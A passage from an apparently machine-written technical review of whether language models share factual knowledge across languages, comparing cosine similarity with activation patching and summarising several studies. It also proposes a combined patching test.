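Transfer worked for the answers that had high cosines. With subtraction, the same models had high cosines and successful transfer for the answer 0 but not for 1, so a general difference in model quality can't explain the pattern. Training on a second copy of the addition task under another name left the mean cosine at 0.003, which rules out extra training as the cause of the high cosines. The results were similar when Riemenschneider and Frank froze the models and trained only the classifier.

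This supports cosine as a sign of transfer more strongly than any correlation between natural languages does, but a high cosine didn't make the languages interchangeable. When Riemenschneider and Frank read one language's final states with the other language's unembeddings, the models trained on addition and the larger-number task gave the correct answer only 12.5% of the time. This may be partly because subtracting the means removes any constant difference between the languages from the cosine, but that difference still affects the readout.

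### Shared neighbourhoods and shared coordinates

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of the same distinction. The title refers to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data converge on similar representations of the world. Two representations are geometrically similar if the same items are close together in both. They are aligned if they also encode the same information along the same directions, so that a classifier trained on one works on the other.

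Cosine between matched prompts is closer to a measure of alignment than of geometry, because a rotation can reduce every matched cosine to zero without changing the geometry. This holds as long as a common direction isn't inflating the cosines. Gaber and colleagues and Riemenschneider and Frank both subtracted the means to prevent this. The plateau near 0.8 in BLOOM and LLaMA2 comes from raw cosines, so it isn't comparable to the 0.843 in the arithmetic models.

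Doshi and colleagues tested their theory by training transformers on artificial languages. Each sentence starts from one abstract symbol, which branches into more specific symbols and finally into 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels of this tree but have separate rules and symbols below. In the theory, a network that predicts the next token optimally first infers the upper levels from the tokens it has read, then works back down to the next one. Its middle layers contain the shared levels, so translated sentences should be geometrically most similar there. The trained transformers showed this pattern.

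This similarity appeared even between two models that were each trained on only one of the languages. The models were trained separately, so the similarity can't have depended on shared coordinates.

Doshi and colleagues measured alignment within one bilingual model by training a linear classifier to identify a shared symbol from hidden states in the first language, then testing it on the second. Without sentences that mixed the two languages, more training data made their representations geometrically similar but not aligned. With mixed sentences, the amount of data needed for alignment was inversely proportional to how often parts of a sentence switched language. If 1% of these parts switch instead of 10%, the model needs about ten times as many sentences, because only the switches provide evidence of which expressions correspond.

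Yet the arithmetic models aligned their numbers without any mixed text, because the tasks left only one possible correspondence. The statistics of English probably leave only one too. For example, "the" is far more common than "spice" in both copies, and the two words have different neighbours. But the copies didn't align in ordinary training. The matched cosine was 0.013 in the 7-billion-parameter model after about 140 billion tokens. Riemenschneider and Frank acknowledge that a model may not learn a correspondence even if it is unique. It is unclear why their small models learned theirs and a far larger language model didn't.

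Mixed text isn't a reliable remedy in natural languages either. Heavy mixing gave a score of 71.8% for the two copies of English, but the best of nine mixing settings for English and Arabic reached only 2.2%.

### Training for higher similarity

If similarity causes transfer, training a model to have more similar representations should improve it. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this on XLM-R, an encoder with 270 million parameters. They trained it on translated sentences in four language pairs, using seven combinations of three losses. The sentence-level loss is a contrastive one. For a sentence vector $z$, its translation $z^+$ and the other vectors $z_j$ in the same batch,

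$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,z^+)}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z,\,z_j)}}$$

The first loss fell when a sentence became more similar to its translation than to other sentences, which served as a mismatched baseline. A second loss did something similar for tokens, and a third was the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words.

Next, Veitsman and colleagues trained the models in English on two tasks, sorting sentences by topic and labelling each word's part of speech, and tested them in nine other languages. Distances between languages in the eighth of twelve layers generally fell, except with the token-level loss alone. Sentence cosines mostly rose by less than 0.02, partly because some were already very high (Spanish and English started at about 0.98).

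The earlier alignment made little difference when all of XLM-R's parameters were trained on the English task. Topic accuracy changed by −4 to +1 percentage points and word-labelling accuracy by −3 to +4. When only a final linear layer was trained, every combination that included the sentence-level loss raised topic accuracy by 10 to 15 points, from 72%. For word labelling, the largest gains, 6 to 10 points, came from the fill-in loss alone, which doesn't directly reward similarity. Using all three losses together lowered word-labelling accuracy by 1 to 4 points, even though it brought the languages' representations closer.

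Veitsman and colleagues explain the difference using gradients, which give the direction in which a change to the parameters would increase a loss fastest. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the alignment loss and $g_t$ that of the task. A small alignment step of size $\eta$ changes the task loss to approximately

$$L_t(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_t(\theta) - \eta\, g_t \cdot g_a$$

A step that brings the languages closer has no first-order effect on the task loss if the alignment and task gradients are at right angles, but makes it worse if they point in opposing directions. The gradients for topic sorting tended to point in a similar direction to those for alignment, while the gradients for word labelling were often nearly at right angles to them or opposed.

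So higher similarity can help, but mainly when the task can use whatever training made similar. The study tested only one encoder and did not test factual recall, which requires more than recognising a question's topic.

### Removing a fact from one language

Controlled training data can also show, without any measure of similarity, that a real fact has transferred from one language to another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model with 572 million parameters, pretrained on English, and continued its training on Persian text. They tested 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. The model had to choose the right object from five similar candidates, such as cities plausible for that person.

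One version of the Persian text lacked every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object of a tested fact, and a stricter version lacked every sentence that mentioned the subject. A control version lost a comparable amount of text at random but kept all mentions of the subjects and objects.

| Persian training text | Persian accuracy | When the English answer is right | When the English answer is wrong |
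|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without subject and object together | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The random removals made almost no difference, so the smaller amount of text doesn't explain the drop from 46.6% to 32.4%. When only sentences containing both the subject and the object were removed, the model did better than in the strict version, even on questions it got wrong in English. Oji and colleagues think it could still piece the facts together from neighbouring sentences.

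In the strict version, the model was trained on no Persian text about the subjects, but it was 15.5 points more likely to answer a question correctly in Persian if it also answered correctly in English. This gap was 3.4 points before any Persian training. With 500 questions, the standard error of the 15.5-point gap is about 4 points if the questions are independent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. For questions the model answered correctly in English, Persian accuracy also rose with the subject's frequency in the English data, from near the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions to about 50% for more common ones. These results are good evidence that some facts transferred from English to Persian.

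Some of the gap could still come from questions that are easier to guess in both languages. A person's name may suggest the same country in English and Persian, and a model that had not yet learned Persian would miss that cue in the Persian question. The similar candidates make such guesses harder but don't rule them out. Training a new model on the strict Persian text without any English would measure how accurate guessing alone can be. None of the seven models in the study was trained this way.

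### From transfer experiments to cosine

When researchers set how many times a model sees a fact in training, the fact's popularity can no longer explain both its frequency in Arabic and the model's accuracy in English. The experiments with two copies of English also hold grammar and meaning constant, which is impossible when comparing natural languages.

None of these studies changes only the cosine between two hidden states. Tying embeddings makes tokens more similar, but it also means that whatever the model learns about one token directly changes the other. This second effect could explain the transfer, with the higher cosine as a by-product. Adding an order-based task to arithmetic also changes both the cosine and what the model computes. The experiments show that certain changes to training cause transfer and that cosine often rises with it, but not that raising the cosine by other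 means would have the same effect.

The models are also small by current standards, and Gaber and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Their invented facts are simple links between a name and an attribute, whereas Canada's capital appears in maps, news and many related facts. These experiments also largely excluded translated documents and names spelled the same in several languages, which ordinary multilingual data contain. Facts may therefore transfer between languages more easily in a large commercial model. The conditions ranked mostly the same with a second set of invented facts about people with common names, so the results are less likely to depend on unusual names. The arithmetic experiments are further from factual recall because the models calculate answers to problems they haven't seen before.

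None of the five studies reports the cosine between hidden states for two prompts about the same stored fact, but the models trained on invented facts could be used to test this. If the ordinary English-Arabic model was trained on a fact 1,000 times in each language and can answer in both, it must have learned the fact mostly separately in each language, because exposure in one barely helps in the other. Researchers could compare its cosines for such facts with those in a model that does share facts between languages, using mismatched prompts as a baseline in each. If the difference between matched and mismatched prompts were equally large in both models, cosine couldn't distinguish one shared fact from two separately learned copies.

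## Replacing hidden states to test what the model uses

Cosine similarity compares two hidden states but doesn't show how the model uses either. To test this, a researcher can replace one state with the other and let the model finish running. If a state from an English prompt about Canada still works in the middle of a Chinese prompt, the two languages share something that the later layers can use. How much sharing the test finds depends on where the researcher swaps the states and what counts as success.

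### From Madrid to Ottawa

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", and completes the Chinese sentence about Spain's capital with the Chinese word for Madrid. Activation patching combines the two runs:

1. Run the English prompt and save the hidden state at the last token of "Canada" after some layer $\ell$.
2. Run the Chinese prompt about Spain as far as layer $\ell$.
3. Overwrite the state at the last token of the Chinese word for Spain with the saved state.
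4. Run the remaining layers and read the answer.

The English prompt is the donor and the Chinese prompt is the recipient. If $j$ and $i$ are the positions of the two country names, the swap is

$$h_i^{\ell}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow h_j^{\ell}(\text{donor})$$

If the model answers with the Chinese word for Ottawa after the swap, the English state contained something about Canada that the later layers could use in a Chinese sentence. The Chinese prompt has to be about a different country. If both prompts were about Canada, the answer would be Ottawa before and after the swap, even if the inserted state had no effect.

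Some swaps succeed automatically. After the last layer, the final-token state alone determines the next token, so replacing it always gives the donor's output, whatever the cosine between the two states. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a place a complete cut, because everything that distinguishes the two prompts has to pass through it. If the prompts have the same length, the states at all positions of one layer also form a complete cut. Replacing the states at a complete cut has the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, so success there can't show whether two languages share a format. Patching is more informative when the rest of the recipient's run could still have produced Madrid.

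### Sufficiency and necessity

Ablation removes the contents of a hidden state, for example by replacing the state with noise or with the average state over many prompts. If ablating the state at "Canada" stops a model from naming Canada's capital, that state was necessary for the answer. A successful patch instead shows that a state was sufficient to change the answer, given the rest of the recipient's prompt.

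A state can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient to produce it. For example, ablating the state at "capital" might well ruin the answer about Canada, but inserting that state into a prompt about Spain wouldn't produce Ottawa. If the model has the same information elsewhere, a state can also be sufficient but not necessary.

Causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues, ablates the subject and then tests which hidden states are sufficient to restore the answer. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* used this method to find that facts about cities sit in similar layers whatever the language. In all four models it tested, the states that restored the answer formed two groups, one at the country name in the middle layers and one later.

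Finding that similar layers matter in both languages is weak evidence that the languages share a stored fact. A single layer of a model with 35 billion parameters has hundreds of millions of parameters, so the model could store Ottawa separately for English and German within the same layer. Causal tracing also restores a state from the same prompt in the same language, so it doesn't test whether the model can use a state from one language when answering in the other.

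### Moving concepts between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did make that swap, using word translation in Llama 2 7B. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a word to translate. For instance, the donor might ask for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the recipient for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They first replaced the final-token state at one layer at a time, over 200 pairs of prompts:

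| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

The final-token state evidently contained the output language from about layer 12, but the concept only from about layer 16. Between those layers, a cosine would compare two final-token states that did not yet contain their prompts' concepts. These layers don't apply to factual questions. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order in factual recall, with the content appearing before the language.

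In their next experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced the states at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer through the final layer. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", taking the concept from the donor and the output language from the recipient's prompt.

The model might still have treated the inserted state as a German word and translated it from German. To test this, they averaged the states for one concept over prompts with five different input languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_{\text{book}}$ and a language part $z_i$, then

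$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_i = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i$$

and the concept part survives the averaging. If the concept part were different in each language, Dumas and colleagues expected the average to be a muddle. It actually made the correct Chinese word more likely than a single donor did, and the same happened in five other models. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages didn't help.

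*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* uses a similar test on facts. It mixes the hidden states for the Dutch and English versions of a question in varying proportions:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) + (1-\alpha)\, h(\text{capital of Canada})$$

When the city's name in either language counted as correct, accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two original languages. The paper concludes that the two languages probably share a representation of the fact.

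Mixing two states is a weaker test than it seems, because both already lead to the right answer. In the toy model with two answers, the states A = (10, 1, 0) and C = (−10, 1, 0) both give Ottawa. Their average, (0, 1, 0), gives Ottawa with the same scores, even though the cosine between A and C is −0.98. To the extent that the later layers respond linearly, averaging the states averages their effects. Those layers aren't fully linear, so successful mixing in the middle of a network is still some evidence that the states are compatible. Moving "book" into a prompt about "lemon" is better evidence, because the model would otherwise have given a different answer to that prompt.

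The same paper also computes steering vectors, such as the hidden state for "love" minus the one for "hate", and adds them during generation to push the text towards a topic. Vectors for the same topic in different languages had cosines of about 0.8, but this did not guarantee the same effect. The English vectors generally steered text in other languages better than vectors from those languages did, perhaps because they were less noisy.

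### Moving facts between separately trained models

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) patched hidden states between models that had never shared parameters. Each of their main models has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. In a sample of the non-English training text, at most 0.1% of the lines were English.

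Two such models have no reason to use the same coordinates, so Zhou and colleagues looked for a rotation between them. They put an English model's states for several thousand sentences into the rows of a matrix $X$, put another model's states for the translations into $Y$, and found the matrix $W$ that solves

$$\min_W |XW - Y|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad W^\top W = I$$

The condition allows only rotations and reflections. Before the rotation, choosing the sentence with the highest cosine found the correct translation 0.2% of the time in the last layer, which is close to chance with about 1,000 test sentences. After the rotation, it did so 88.7% of the time on average across 36 language pairs, so the raw cosines had reflected almost none of the shared content.

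Even the rotated states weren't very close to their targets. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the remaining difference at layer 8 was 79–93% as large as the target states. If all the states had the same length, a relative difference of $r$ would mean an average cosine of $1 - r^2/2$, or about 0.57 to 0.69. Still, the nearest rotated state at that layer was the correct translation 98% of the time for French and 92% for Arabic.

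Next, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the rotated states carried facts. They used 30 countries and their capitals, which give 870 combinations of a donor country and a different recipient country. In the recipient model, they replaced the states at the last token of the country name with the rotated donor states, from a starting layer through the final layer. They reused the rotations they had fitted earlier on whole sentences, without adjusting them for country names.

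With English donors and recipients in French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese, the results for capitals were:

| Inserted state | Success, range over five languages | Success in German |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient model's own state for the donor country | 76–98% | 98% |
| Rotated English state | 66–85% | 85% |
| Random vector | About 50% | About 50% |

Unrotated English states did worse than the random vectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that an unrotated state still gives the recipient a coherent signal, but one pointing in the wrong direction.

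A replacement counts as a success if it raises the probability of the donor's capital at all, even if Ottawa rises only from 0.1% to 0.2% and the model still answers Madrid. So the 85% is not the share of prompts on which the German model named the donor's capital, although the paper describes the result as flipping the prediction. Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer for each language by its results on these pairs, which probably raised the figures a little. With the starting layer fixed at 2, the rotated states succeeded 79.7% of the time in German.

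The 50% for random vectors applies only to capitals. Here are the results for all seven relations between the English and German models, with that fixed starting layer:

| Relation | Pairs | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
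| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

The rotation scored 48 points higher than the random vectors for continents, but only 14 points higher for composers. Comparing it with 50% instead would make it seem to fail for continents and do well for composers. The last two rows are also based on very little data, since eight facts are enough to make 56 pairs.

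The random vectors match the mean and covariance of the English model's states, but Zhou and colleagues don't mention rotating them. The vectors may have failed partly because they were in the wrong coordinates. A rotated state for a third country would be a better control. For example, inserting the rotated state for Japan should make Tokyo more likely but not Ottawa.

It is also unclear which model supplied the fact. The inserted state may have contained only "Canada", and the German model may then have retrieved "Ottawa" from its own parameters. Researchers could settle this by taking the state from a donor that has learned an invented fact, such as one of Gaber and colleagues', and inserting it into a recipient that was never trained on or given that fact. If the recipient then gave the right answer, the fact must have come from the inserted state.

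Dumas and colleagues exchanged states between languages without a rotation, so a multilingual model might not need one. But in Gaber and colleagues' ordinary model, the two copies of English had similar embeddings only after a linear map. If an English state fails in a Chinese prompt, a rotation is worth trying before concluding that the two languages share nothing.

### States that the model never produces

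A patched model may behave in ways it never would in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural states of some kind lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They also tested three common methods that change or reconstruct parts of a state, and all three produced states that differed from the model's natural ones.

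Replacing a whole state avoids this problem because the inserted state comes from a real run. However, that state would not normally occur here, since the rest of the prompt is about Spain. Averaged and rotated states are artificial even before they are inserted.

Grant and colleagues consider some unnatural states harmless. If the later layers don't use the difference, just as the toy model doesn't use the first coordinate, the output stays the same. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that ordinary prompts don't, and the researcher may mistake that pathway for the model's normal mechanism. Whether a difference matters also depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the answer could still mislead someone studying a layer between the replaced state and the output.

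A researcher can at least check how unusual an inserted state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers, measures the distance of a patched state $a$ from the mean $\mu$ of natural states, relative to their covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

By default, it flags states with $D$ above 2. This seems much too strict for long vectors, because even natural states with 768 normally distributed coordinates would typically have a $D$ of about √768, or 28. Setting the threshold from natural states not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would be safer. A flagged state isn't necessarily misleading, but its effect needs more support from other tests.

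### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Researchers often replace only one direction of a state to try to isolate a single concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model wasn't using.

Suppose a model's state is (1, 0) for Canada and (−1, 0) for Spain. The later layers ignore the first coordinate. The second would favour Ottawa if it were positive, but it is 0 in both runs. Now patch from Canada into Spain along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

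$$(-1, 0) + \big(v \cdot (2, 0)\big)\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the model moves towards Ottawa. Replacing the whole state would have given (1, 0) and had no effect. The patch along $v$ combined the first coordinate, which differs between the countries but doesn't affect the answer, with the second, which affects the answer but is the same for both countries.

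Makelov and colleagues found such directions inside MLPs in real models, including in factual recall. They think patching the hidden states passed between layers is less prone to the problem. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

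Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a practical check that doesn't require settling this dispute. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching directions at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the example, patching along $v$ changes the second coordinate by +1, patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by −1, and the sum is 0. If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, the combined effect of the other directions must have the opposite sign.

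Training a direction to make the donor's answer as likely as possible often produced a patch with a larger effect than replacing the whole prompt. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching along one such direction in the last final-token state had three times the effect of replacing the whole prompt. Most of the excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the effect of the whole prompt instead. Researchers who report a patch along one direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole state.

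### Backups and editing

Backup components can make an ablation misleading in the opposite way. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that some components become active only after a researcher disables another. If the model still answers Ottawa after an ablation at "Canada", it may have used that state before the ablation and a backup afterward.

Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers for most facts, so this is a realistic concern for factual recall. Ablating both routes together can show that the model needs at least one of them. But a researcher has to know where the second route is to ablate it, so an ablation that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that removes the answer.

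Redundancy can also hide the effect of a patch. If a researcher replaces the state at one layer but leaves the states at later layers unchanged, the model may recover Spain from elsewhere in the prompt. This is one reason to replace the states at a position from a chosen layer through the last, as Dumas and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues did.

Finding where a model recalls a fact doesn't tell us where to edit it. Makelov and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), could replace a fact with a small change to a model's weights, even in layers where the fact didn't appear to be stored. Makelov and colleagues explain this by their dormant pathways, since an edit can create a new route to the answer without changing the old one. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove where a fact is stored. This is less of a problem when testing whether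 two prompts use the same fact, because patching replaces hidden states in a particular run and leaves the weights unchanged.

### A test for one pair of questions

A combined test could start by asking for the capital of Canada in English and Chinese, using one template per language. The Chinese question about Spain would be the recipient, the prompt whose hidden states are replaced. The model would have to answer every question correctly before any intervention. The researcher would measure the cosine between the English and Chinese states for Canada at each layer, at the country name and at the last token. For a baseline, they would compare the English state for Canada with Chinese states for other countries.

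At the same layers and positions, they would then insert several donors into the Chinese question about Spain:

| Donor | Purpose | Expected answer if the languages share usable content |
|---|---|---|
| Canada in Chinese | Shows whether a patch can work at this position | Ottawa |
| Canada in English | Tests the matched pair | Ottawa |
| Japan in English | Tests whether the effect depends on the country | Tokyo |
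| Random vectors | Show the effect of a general disturbance | No consistent change towards Ottawa or Tokyo |

The researcher should draw random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural states at that position, and average the results over many draws. If the English donor states need a rotation, the random vectors should get the same one.

A suitable measure is the change in the odds of Ottawa against Madrid:

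$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\text{Ottawa})}{P_{\text{patched}}(\text{Madrid})} - \log\frac{P_{\text{original}}(\text{Ottawa})}{P_{\text{original}}(\text{Madrid})}$$

These should be the probabilities of the complete Chinese names, not just their first tokens. Suppose Ottawa has a probability of 0.1% and Madrid 90% before the patch. If the patch changes them to 60% and 5%, $\Delta$ is 9.3. If the patch only raises Ottawa to 0.2%, $\Delta$ is 0.7 and the model still answers Madrid, so the researcher should report both $\Delta$ and the final answer.

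With a high cosine between the English and Chinese states for Canada, the main possible results would be:

| Canada in Chinese | Canada in English | Japan in English | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | Ottawa | Tokyo | The languages share usable content about the country |
| Ottawa | Madrid | Madrid | Only a similar direction, unless a rotation makes the English donors work |
| Ottawa | Ottawa | Ottawa | An effect that isn't specific to Canada |
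| Madrid | Madrid | Madrid | Nothing about shared content, because patching doesn't work here |

Even the first result doesn't show that the state contained a retrieved fact, because the state at the country name may have contained only "Canada". To check, the researcher could insert the same English state into a Chinese question about which continent Spain is on. If the answer becomes North America, the state contains the country, and the Chinese question determines which fact the model recalls about it. If the answer becomes Ottawa, the state contains either the capital itself or enough of the original question to find it. A linear shortcut like Wang and colleagues' could help distinguish these last two possibilities by testing whether Ottawa can be read from the state without running the later layers.

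The claim that both prompts retrieve and use the same fact needs one more test. The researcher would run the original Chinese question about Canada again, but replace its hidden state with the average hidden state for other countries. If the model stops answering Ottawa, it was using the original state. The claim is well supported if, in addition, the English state restores the answer, Ottawa can be read directly from the English state, and the Japanese and random donors don't restore the answer. If the model still answers Ottawa after the replacement, it may have a backup way to produce the answer, so the result is inconclusive.

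A result from one pair of questions could be a fluke, so the researcher would repeat the experiment with many countries, counting each country rather than each pair of countries as one observation. They could compare each country's cosine with the size of its patching effect at the same layer. If countries with higher cosines consistently had larger effects, researchers could use cosine instead of patching, with less compute, for that model, layer and kind of question.
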